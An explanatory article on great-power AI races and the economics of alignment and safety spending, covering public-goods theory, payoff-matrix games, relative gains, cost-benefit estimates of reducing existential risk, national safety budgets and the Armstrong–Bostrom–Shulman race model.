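# Great-power competition, AI capability races and the shared benefits of alignment work

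## The claim and the ideas behind it: public goods, free riding and races

Great-power competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, over who builds and controls the most capable AI systems. Governments and companies in this rivalry divide money, computing power and researchers between capabilities work and alignment work. Capabilities work extends what an AI system can do, whether or not the system does what its developers want. Alignment work aims to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers testing, security and human control over systems already in use.

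A common argument in AI policy holds that competition tilts this division toward capabilities. A state or company that pulls ahead keeps much of the gain, whether as profit, military strength or influence, while the benefit of making AI safe goes to everyone, rivals included. Each side then does best for itself by pushing ahead and leaving the safety bill to others, even though all of them would be better off if all of them paid. The argument has four parts, and each needs its own evidence:

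1. Capability gains stay with whoever makes them.
2. Safety gains spread to all.
3. Each side therefore spends less on safety than would be best for all of them together.
4. Rivalry between great powers makes this worse.

The statements about who keeps which gains are factual claims about how fast methods leak, how long a lead lasts and how far an accident reaches. The conclusion that too little is spent is economic, and it could hold among companies in a single country with no foreign rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, makes the commercial argument that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to pay for reducing them. Governments add to the pressure because a country that thinks others are not adopting safety measures may hesitate to adopt measures that slow its own developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)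 also treats free riding, or enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, as a separate problem from racing.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses what a race between states could add. If the United States and China both placed enormous value on being first to reach artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), they would probably have less time for alignment and would divert resources from it. They would also find it harder to cooperate on safety research and would keep more secrets. This secrecy complicates the four-part argument, because safety findings that a state keeps to itself do not spread to all. A rivalry strong enough to make the fourth statement true could therefore make the second partly false.

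### Public goods, and where AI fits

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with rice but not a symphony. It is excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. An owner can fence off land, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from walking in its light. Paul Samuelson put rivalry at the centre of the theory of public goods in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. The two tests together give four kinds of good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry explains, and AI includes examples of each.

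| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: food, clothes; an AI chip, an engineer's working day | Club good: a film in a cinema; a training method that a company keeps secret |
| Non-excludable | Common good: fish stocks; the capacity of free public websites, which AI data collectors can overload | Public good: national defence; a published safety method, a low risk of an AI catastrophe |

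A published safety method is a public good because any number of developers can use it at once and its discoverer cannot withdraw it, but the chips that run it are private goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for the steam engine: the idea is a public good and each engine is a private one.

By these tests, though, a discovery that makes models more capable is no different from one that makes them safer. Copying it uses nothing up, and only secrecy, law or a shortage of chips keeps rivals from exploiting it. Goods can also change category. Radio was a public good when anybody with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude listeners. Whether rivals get safety gains but not capability gains therefore depends on how well developers guard their capability research and how freely they publish their safety research, not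 on the nature of the two kinds of knowledge.

A low risk of catastrophe is a public good in a stricter sense. No state can opt out of it, and a state that pays to lower the risk cannot withhold the benefit from a rival. Economists would call the rival's benefit an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than whoever acts.

The phrase "global public good" was in use in discussions of safe AI by August 2016, when *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) applied it to safe superintelligence deployed for the benefit of humanity. The essay appeared on the website of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It borrowed a classification from Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, which sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. Defence against asteroids is a "single best effort" good because one capable country can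 supply it for everybody, and often has enough self-interest to do so. Nuclear non-proliferation is a "mutual restraint" good, which exists only as long as many countries refrain from something that each has reason to do.

Wulfsohn grouped the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence with asteroid defence, and the temptation to capture its benefits for one nation with non-proliferation. He expected governments in charge of AI development to make a substantial attempt at the technical problem if they were not racing. On this early account, racing was a larger worry for technical research than free riding.

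Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) treated the subject more fully in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published that March by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They made the free-rider argument that a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture the whole benefit, so companies and countries may wait for others to invest. They also distinguished the knowledge that safety research produces from the resources it uses. Computing power, funding and specialised talent are rival and excludable, so a researcher working on safety is unavailable to the capabilities team.

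Blomquist and colleagues were also wary of the label. Calling safety everybody's responsibility can take pressure off the few developers and states that create most of the risk, and a company that expects to give its findings away may invest less in finding them. They also raised two complications that affect the size of the problem. A large state may gain enough from safety to pay for it alone, and some safety work also raises capabilities.

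### Safety knowledge and safety precautions

The word "safety" covers two things with different economics. Safety knowledge consists of findings and methods that others can use. Safety precautions are the care a developer takes with its own system, such as testing it for longer or delaying its release. A rival can quickly copy a published test, but it still has to run the test on its own system and fix the problems it finds, which can take months. That work protects outsiders only from the system of the company that does it.

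In Barrett's scheme, knowledge is a "single best effort" good. Precautions look more like his "weakest link" goods, such as eradicating a disease, where supply depends on whoever does least. Blomquist and colleagues also compare unsafe AI development to disease, since in one place it could endanger people everywhere. Even with excellent safety knowledge, the world would still be in danger if a single developer at the frontier were careless.

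Some evidence suggests that developers are already slow to adopt known safety methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, it describes the science as comparatively mature and lists standardisation and adoption among the main obstacles. It recommends stronger incentives and accountability, because better methods alone will not make developers use them.

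A rival that shares knowledge, by contrast, may lose very little. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), compared some safety advances with the information on aviation safety that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same customers. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points to an exception, tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where cooperation could leak national-security information to the other side.

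Sharing research cheaply does not remove the free-rider problem either, because someone must first pay for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory safety research may be in short supply because its costs are fixed and upfront, and its results spill over to others. Precautions pose a more direct problem, because a developer that delays a release to take them loses time, which puts it at a disadvantage in a race.

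### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, each have one unit of budget to spend. The numbers here are invented, and only their order affects the choices that follow. A unit spent on safety gives each state a benefit of 0.6, whichever one spends it. A unit spent on capabilities gives the spender a benefit of 0.9 and the other state a loss of 0.5, because the other state becomes relatively weaker or less secure.

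If both choose safety, each gets 0.6 from its own spending and 0.6 from the other's, for a total of 1.2. If both choose capabilities, each gets 0.9 from its own spending and loses 0.5 to the other's, leaving 0.4. If only A chooses capabilities, A gets 0.9 from its own spending and 0.6 from B's, for a total of 1.5, while B gets 0.6 from its own and loses 0.5 to A's, leaving 0.1. The table lists A's payoff first.

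| | B: safety | B: capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A: safety | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.1, 1.5 |
| A: capabilities | 1.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Whatever B does, A gains 0.3 by switching from safety to capabilities. Its payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5 if B spends on safety, and from 0.1 to 0.4 if B spends on capabilities. The same is true for B, so both spend on capabilities and each gets 0.4, when both could have had 1.2. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

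The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same structure from an ordinary public good. Two neighbours who are not competing with each other each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one pays alone, that neighbour loses 50 and the other gains 100, so neither pays and the station is not built.

The same is true of the two states. If a rival's capabilities do no damage, joint capabilities spending yields 0.9 each, while a lone defector still gets 1.5 and its partner gets 0.6. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, produced by free riding alone. Restoring the damage of 0.5 raises each state's loss from failing to cooperate from 0.3 to 0.8, but it doesn't change either state's choice. In this simple game, then, rivalry increases the harm from underspending without making either state underspend more. Rivalry would change the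 spending itself only if the lead were worth something to the state that holds it, beyond the 0.9.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI developers and similarly splits the incentive to race into three components: discounting of the future, the externality of a shared hazard, and a contest between the developers. Hazard means the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A policy that worked on one component could leave the others unchanged. For instance, making developers pay for the danger they impose on outsiders would not by itself remove the prize for coming first.

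### When the race is a stag hunt

The result above depends on racing alone having a higher payoff than joint safety, 1.5 against 1.2. A shared danger could reverse that order, for example if both states faced an accident risk with an expected loss of 0.4 each as soon as either raced, and a second racer added nothing to that risk.

| | B: safety | B: capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A: safety | 1.2, 1.2 | −0.3, 1.1 |
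| A: capabilities | 1.1, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

If B chooses safety, A now prefers safety as well, since 1.2 exceeds 1.1. If B races, A still prefers to race, since 0 exceeds −0.3. This is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. It has two Nash equilibria, joint safety and joint racing, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A needs to be more than 75 percent sure that B will choose safety before choosing it too, which is a high threshold for rivals.

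A promise to cooperate does little in a prisoner's dilemma unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating. In a stag hunt, it can be enough for each side to see that the other is keeping its word.

Several authors think the real race is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues this for superintelligence because the race is so dangerous to the racers themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about artificial general intelligence, reaches the same structure by assigning values to the outcomes. It argues that cooperation with limited verification would reduce the risks without making military escalation more likely, and so raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which puts it above racing while the other side holds back. A reader who doubts that states could verify each other's restraint would not raise the value as far, and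 might conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma after all.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, and his worst outcome is to honour the limits while the rival quietly accelerates. A player in either game can fear that outcome. The minister is in a prisoner's dilemma if he would cheat even when certain that the rival would not, and in a stag hunt if that certainty would lead him to comply.

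### Relative gains

A state that values its lead for its own sake has a further reason to cheat. Scholars of international relations debated this motive in the 1980s and 1990s as "relative gains". Liberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about their own gains, and concluded that institutions could help them cooperate. Realists replied that without a common government, a state must also worry about what its partner gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, drew on the realist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that an insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?" because if the gains divide two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists", which fear that others will pull ahead of them but do not necessarily want to dominate. They differ in how sensitive they are to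 a gap.

To add such sensitivity to the worked example, suppose a state values its own payoff plus *k* times its lead over the rival. A unit spent on safety gives each side 0.6 and doesn't change the lead, so it is worth 0.6 whatever the value of *k*. A unit spent on capabilities gives the spender 0.9 and increases its lead by 1.4, so it is worth 0.9 + 1.4*k*. At *k* = 0.5 that is 1.6, which raises the advantage of capabilities over safety from 0.3 to 1.0. Rivalry can therefore worsen the shortfall in safety spending, because a benefit that both states receive equally adds nothing to either state's lead, however large the benefit is.

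*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea. It models a state's security as *U* = *m* − *ψn*, where *m* is the state's own capability, *n* is its rival's, and *ψ* (psi) is the intensity of the rivalry. If alignment work slows the growth of capabilities, each state cuts it to the minimum. The formula leaves out alignment, so a state maximising *U* has little reason to do more. The formula alone describes a prisoner's dilemma only if *ψ* is greater than 1. Below that value, two equal states both score higher when both race, so any loss that makes racing a trap must come from misaligned AI, which *U* leaves out. The model fairly describes officials who think only about being overtaken, but it doesn't establish whether real governments think that way.

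The replies to Grieco were about how widely his point applied. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but found that they matter much less when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still as the number of states grows. The stag hunt above partly illustrates the first qualification. The greater the danger both sides see, the more rivalry it takes to undo cooperation. With a shared accident cost of 0.4, any *k* above about 0.07 makes racing alone attractive again and turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 2, *k* would have to exceed 1.2, which means that the state cares more about a point of lead than about a point of its own welfare.

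Snidal's finding about the number of states is less reassuring for AI. He accepted that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate, and two states dominate the AI race.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned where the concern with relative gains comes from. In his model, how much states care about gaps depends on the changing constraints they face, not on a built-in preference for being ahead. Applied to AI, this means *k* has to be explained rather than assumed. A state has good reason to fear a rival's lead if the rival could use it to disable the state's defences, and much less reason if the lead disappears in a few months and gives the rival nothing it can use in the meantime.

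Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the dispute in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993) but did not reach agreement. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other sources of states' sensitivity to gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about larger numbers of states did not depend on those assumptions.

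Whether repetition can sustain cooperation also depends on what a leader can do with its lead. Suppose A and B play the original prisoner's dilemma every year, with no fixed end, and each responds to a single defection by choosing capabilities in every later year. A defector gains 0.3 once and then loses 0.8 in each year that follows. Joint safety can hold if each state can see what the other has done and gives next year's payoff at least 27 percent of the weight of this year's. That is an easy condition for two governments that expect to live with each other for decades. But this reasoning fails if one of them can end the game. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes that once a player can destroy its opponent, the two are playing a different game. A first-mover edge, the lasting gain from reaching a capability before one's rivals, would have the same effect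 if it were large enough to settle the contest for good, because there would be no later year in which to punish the defector.

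## How much a great power would pay for AI safety on its own

Free riding leaves a public good unfunded only if no beneficiary gains enough to pay for it alone. A state as large as the United States might gain that much from AI safety, whatever its rivals do. We can test this with estimates by the economist Charles Jones (2025), who calculated in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* what share of its income a society like the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it doesn't depend on any view about what we owe them. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending to reduce the risk of catastrophes.

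### Jones's calculation

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the $100,000 over those years gives roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. That is a ceiling, because real spending might remove only part of the risk.

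Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) adds that much of the benefit of Covid spending went to those who paid. People who stayed at home protected themselves most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

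To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones uses a model in which the risk falls as spending rises, but by less and less. With *X* for total spending, measured in years of GDP, his formula amounts to

risk = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*X*]

*δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In his baseline, *δ*₀ is 1 percent and the other two are one half, so spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. On these assumptions, he calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He then ran 10 million simulations with different values, including values of *δ*₀ between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of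 the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages are too high because the model mixes its units. The March 2025 draft values the rest of a person's life in years of consumption but treats a decade's income as a single unit, which inflates the baseline benefit tenfold relative to the cost. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but by Jones's figures it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The same mismatch affects the simulations.

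With 340 million Americans, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $34 trillion. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so spending 1 percent of it each year for ten years would cost $3.1 trillion. The benefit would match that cost if the spending lowered the risk by about 0.09 of a percentage point. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 of a point. The reduction would be large enough if the starting risk were nearly 3 percent, or about 4 percent after discounting and allowing for the victims being ten years older. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Spending 1 percent of GDP is therefore justified if the researchers' estimates are right, but not under Jones's more cautious baseline.

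Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a larger figure. They found that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year in exchange for guaranteed safety, even at the very low estimates of risk associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. However, no amount of research funding can guarantee safety.

### One state paying for everyone

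Jones did not specify who would pay. Chevalier suggests national governments, each acting for its own citizens. The American calculation above already fits that case, because it counts only American lives and assigns the whole cost to the United States.

For other states, suppose the total value each places on its citizens' lives is proportional to the size of its economy. Chevalier notes that European estimates of the value of a life are about half of American ones, roughly in line with incomes. Under this assumption, the United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, receives about a quarter of the world's benefit. The table assumes a starting risk of 5 percent and otherwise keeps Jones's baseline, including how much spending a year of American GDP would reduce the risk. Each row shows what a state would do if no other state paid.

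| Share of the world's benefit | Value to the payer of the first dollar spent | Share of removable risk it would pay to remove | Cost per year, for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all states together) | $7.60 | 87% | $9.1 trillion |
| 25% (about the United States) | $1.90 | 47% | $2.9 trillion |
| 17% (about China) | $1.29 | 23% | $1.1 trillion |
| 10% | $0.76 | None | 0 |
| 3% (about Britain) | $0.23 | None | 0 |

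The dollar totals far exceed what safety researchers could use today, so they are not realistic budgets. How a state's share affects its willingness to pay is more informative. A state pays only if its share multiplied by $7.60 exceeds one dollar, which requires a share above about 13 percent. That threshold depends on how much early spending achieves. If the first dollar bought ten times as much safety, a state with a 3 percent share would pay too.

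How much a great power would pay depends just as heavily on the risk. At a starting risk of 1 percent, the first dollar spent on safety is worth $1.52 to the world but only $0.38 to the United States. States should then pay collectively, but none would pay alone. Under these assumptions, free riding stops all spending when the risk is between about 0.7 and 2.6 percent. Above that range, it reduces spending but doesn't stop it.

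### Privileged groups and large allies

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it even if it has to pay the full cost. He argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that some member of such a group will probably provide the good without any agreement, though usually too little of it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may form such a group on AI safety, for instance when they enforce standards that mainly serve their own interests. They also warn that powers acting separately may still provoke each other into racing.

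Olson expected the largest member of a group to carry more than its share, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The table implies the same: once the United States has spent as much as it wants, a further dollar is worth $1 to it but only $0.68 to China, so China adds nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, illustrated this with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. When Big Atlantis buys all the defence it wants for itself, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought, so it buys none. The result is less extreme if Big Atlantis begins to feel the cost, or if Little Atlantis spends some of its savings on more defence.

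They tested the idea on the 14 NATO members with military budgets in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share on defence, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.49. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7 percent. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served its own purposes as well as the alliance's. Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, reports that the model, which relied mainly on economic size, had lost its predictive power by the 1970s.

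Portugal's case matters for AI because some safety work also has private benefits. Companies can sell more reliable models, and armies can use them. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that such benefits bring spending closer to the level that is best for the group, and that distrust among allies can increase their combined forces. But while a distrustful ally's extra soldiers still deter the common enemy, a distrustful AI power may spend its extra money on capabilities, which add to the common danger.

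### How contributions add up

Jones's formula adds every dollar to one total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that free riding depends on how individual efforts combine. Suppose three states make safety efforts of 10, 4 and 1. Everybody receives 15 under a sum rule, 10 (the largest effort) under a best-shot rule, and 1 (the smallest) under a weakest-link rule. If the middle state doubles its effort to 8, the sum rises to 19 but the other two results don't change.

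Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is worse under best shot than under the sum rule, and considerably milder under weakest link. Under best shot, a state that expects another to do better has no reason to contribute. A state that cuts its effort below everyone else's under weakest link immediately lowers its own protection. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play games with each rule, and the players' behaviour strongly confirmed these predictions.

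Safety knowledge fits the best-shot model, which Barrett calls "single best effort", while safety precautions fit the weakest-link model. Where knowledge grows through many small findings, it is closer to a sum of contributions. Either way, a rich state can pay for the research alone, but its money has less effect on other developers' precautions. The milder shortfall that Hirshleifer found for weakest-link goods may not apply to those precautions, because his result concerns contributors who want only the shared good, whereas an AI developer that takes less care may also gain a lead.

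### What governments and companies spend

The American government's main body for testing advanced AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's report on a July 2026 congressional hearing, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill then before Congress would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would need closer to $100 million. On the day of the hearing, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the federal government had pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, 500 times CAISI's annual budget.

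CAISI accounts for only part of federal spending on AI safety, but its budget is far below Jones's figure. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, or 31,000 times CAISI's budget. The case for spending more than $10 million also holds despite the error in his units. At $10 million a life, spending $10 million pays for itself if it lowers each American's risk of death by three in a billion.

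Britain fits the theory badly. In April 2023 its government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, even though the table implies a state of its size would pay nothing. Either early safety work is much more productive than Jones assumed, or Britain expected some benefit of its own, such as influence over the rules.

Spending by China and by private companies is harder to establish. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers, but the 5 percent is an assumption. Gan also cites two much higher benchmarks. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues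 called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### Other reasons for spending so little

Free riding explains little of the American gap. The calculation already leaves out foreign lives, and the United States cannot expect a state with a larger stake to pay instead. Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because no country gains a military or commercial lead by neglecting it. Chevalier estimates that American spending on it implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. Only 9 percent of adults in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small risks, or may not regard extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Even at a tenth of the usual value, reducing AI risk by one percentage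 point would be worth $3.4 trillion to the United States.

Officials may not believe in the risk. They have no record of past AI disasters to consult, and Chevalier asks how the public could judge whether they are spending enough when the probability is subjective. Short political horizons make this worse, because the cost of prevention comes now and the benefit is a disaster that never happens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of a 2023 American order that lapsed after a change of administration. The order had required developers of powerful AI to share safety details with the government.

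Others accept the risk but doubt that money would reduce it. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Jones's paper, feared that $100 billion a year could do harm, because many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones had said in slides from August 2025 that spending of that size was straightforward to justify. There are also practical limits. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the July hearing that experts in testing AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment for $100 million because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. These are good reasons not to spend $310 billion next year, but much weaker reasons to keep spending at $10 million.

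Rivalry does not explain the small research budgets well, because giving CAISI another $90 million would not slow any American developer. Safety research also needs computing power, but in Gan's model a company can take this from the computing power that serves customers and still reach every capability on the original date. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, making this shift early lowers the chance to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress.

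Rivalry does more to discourage precautions. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that preparing for AI emergencies can mean slowing development, limiting how people use a system or paying for standby capacity. Chevalier adds that if the United States restrains its developers, other countries may take more risks to capture the economic gains. A country loses more from such restraint as its rivals catch up.

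## The 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Precautions slow a developer down, so the care it takes depends partly on how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this trade-off formally, and many later models of AI races build on it. Its model includes no research that others could use for free, so it isolates the pressure to finish first, just as the example of two neighbours who fail to build a radio station isolates free riding.

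### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could develop AI with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

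Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ* (mu), with every value equally likely. Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 10, the average gap in capability between two teams is more than 3 points, and the less capable team would usually lose even if it dropped every precaution. If *μ* is 0.1, differences in precautions decide almost every race.

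A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race threatens a state's security. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. But even bitter rivals would take few risks to be first with the next fighter jet.

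### When no team knows its own capability

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Because all the teams in this version are in the same position, they choose the same level of safety, *s*, in equilibrium.

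Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so taking the win from a rival gains it *es*. The expected gain is therefore *ε* × *es*/*μ*. The cost is that its own system is now more dangerous by *ε*, which matters only if the team would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the two are equal:

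*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the disaster risk is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) when *μ* is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. With two teams (*n* = 2), *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the risk is one half. Halving enmity reduces the risk to zero, and doubling the number of teams instead raises it to three quarters.

### Private and public information

Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones because they seldom win and so seldom suffer the consequences of their own carelessness.

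For two teams, we can find the equilibrium by supposing that a team with capability *x* chooses safety *ax*, for some fraction *a*, so that its score is (1 − *a*)*x*. If the team lowers its safety by *ε*, it overtakes its rival if the rival was ahead by less than *ε*/(1 − *a*) in capability. The probability of this is *ε*/[(1 − *a*)*μ*], and each such win is worth *e* × *ax*. The expected loss from lowering safety is *ε* times the team's existing chance of winning, *x*/*μ*. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives *a* = 1/(1 + *e*).

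For *n* teams, Armstrong and colleagues find that safety is *x*/*D*, where *D* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, again up to a limit of 1. The disaster risk is

- 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)*D*] when *μ* is less than *D*
- *D*^*n*/[(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*] otherwise

Under public information, every team knows every capability, and the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win a prize worth *s* − Δ, against (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The leader is safe from this challenge only if its own safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.25, for example, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.5. At 0.6 it would lose, because the second team would rather win with safety just under 0.35 than accept a defeat worth 0.3. Averaged over all possible leads,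 the disaster risk is

- 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when *μ* is less than *e*
- 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*] otherwise

### How the three cases compare

The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |
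| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 3 | 0 | 1/12 (8%) | 17/108 (16%) |

In the first row, with private information, a team's safety is half its capability. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the leader is ahead by more than 1 in a quarter of races and takes every precaution, for a safety of 1. In the other three quarters, its safety equals its lead, which averages 4/9. Average safety over all races is therefore 7/12, and the risk is 5/12.

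The second row halves both enmity and *μ*, which makes public information safer than private. Risk under public information doesn't change, because the typical lead and the lead needed for a given level of safety both halve. Under private information, capabilities also halve, but the divisor 1 + *e* falls only from 2 to 1.5, so the winner's average safety drops from 2/3 to 4/9.

Lowering enmity reduces risk less when teams know only their own capability than when all capabilities are public. A weak team knows that it will win only if its rival is even weaker, and a weaker rival would be less careful. So even with almost no enmity, the team would rather win than lose. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.01, the formulas give a risk of 34 percent under private information and 1 percent under public information.

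In the third row, ability matters more, and public information is again more dangerous than private information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private information a disaster requires a weak winner, so all the teams must be weak. As *μ* grows, the probability of this falls in proportion to 1/*μ*^*n*. Under public information, a disaster only requires the second team to be close behind the first, and the probability of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/*μ*.

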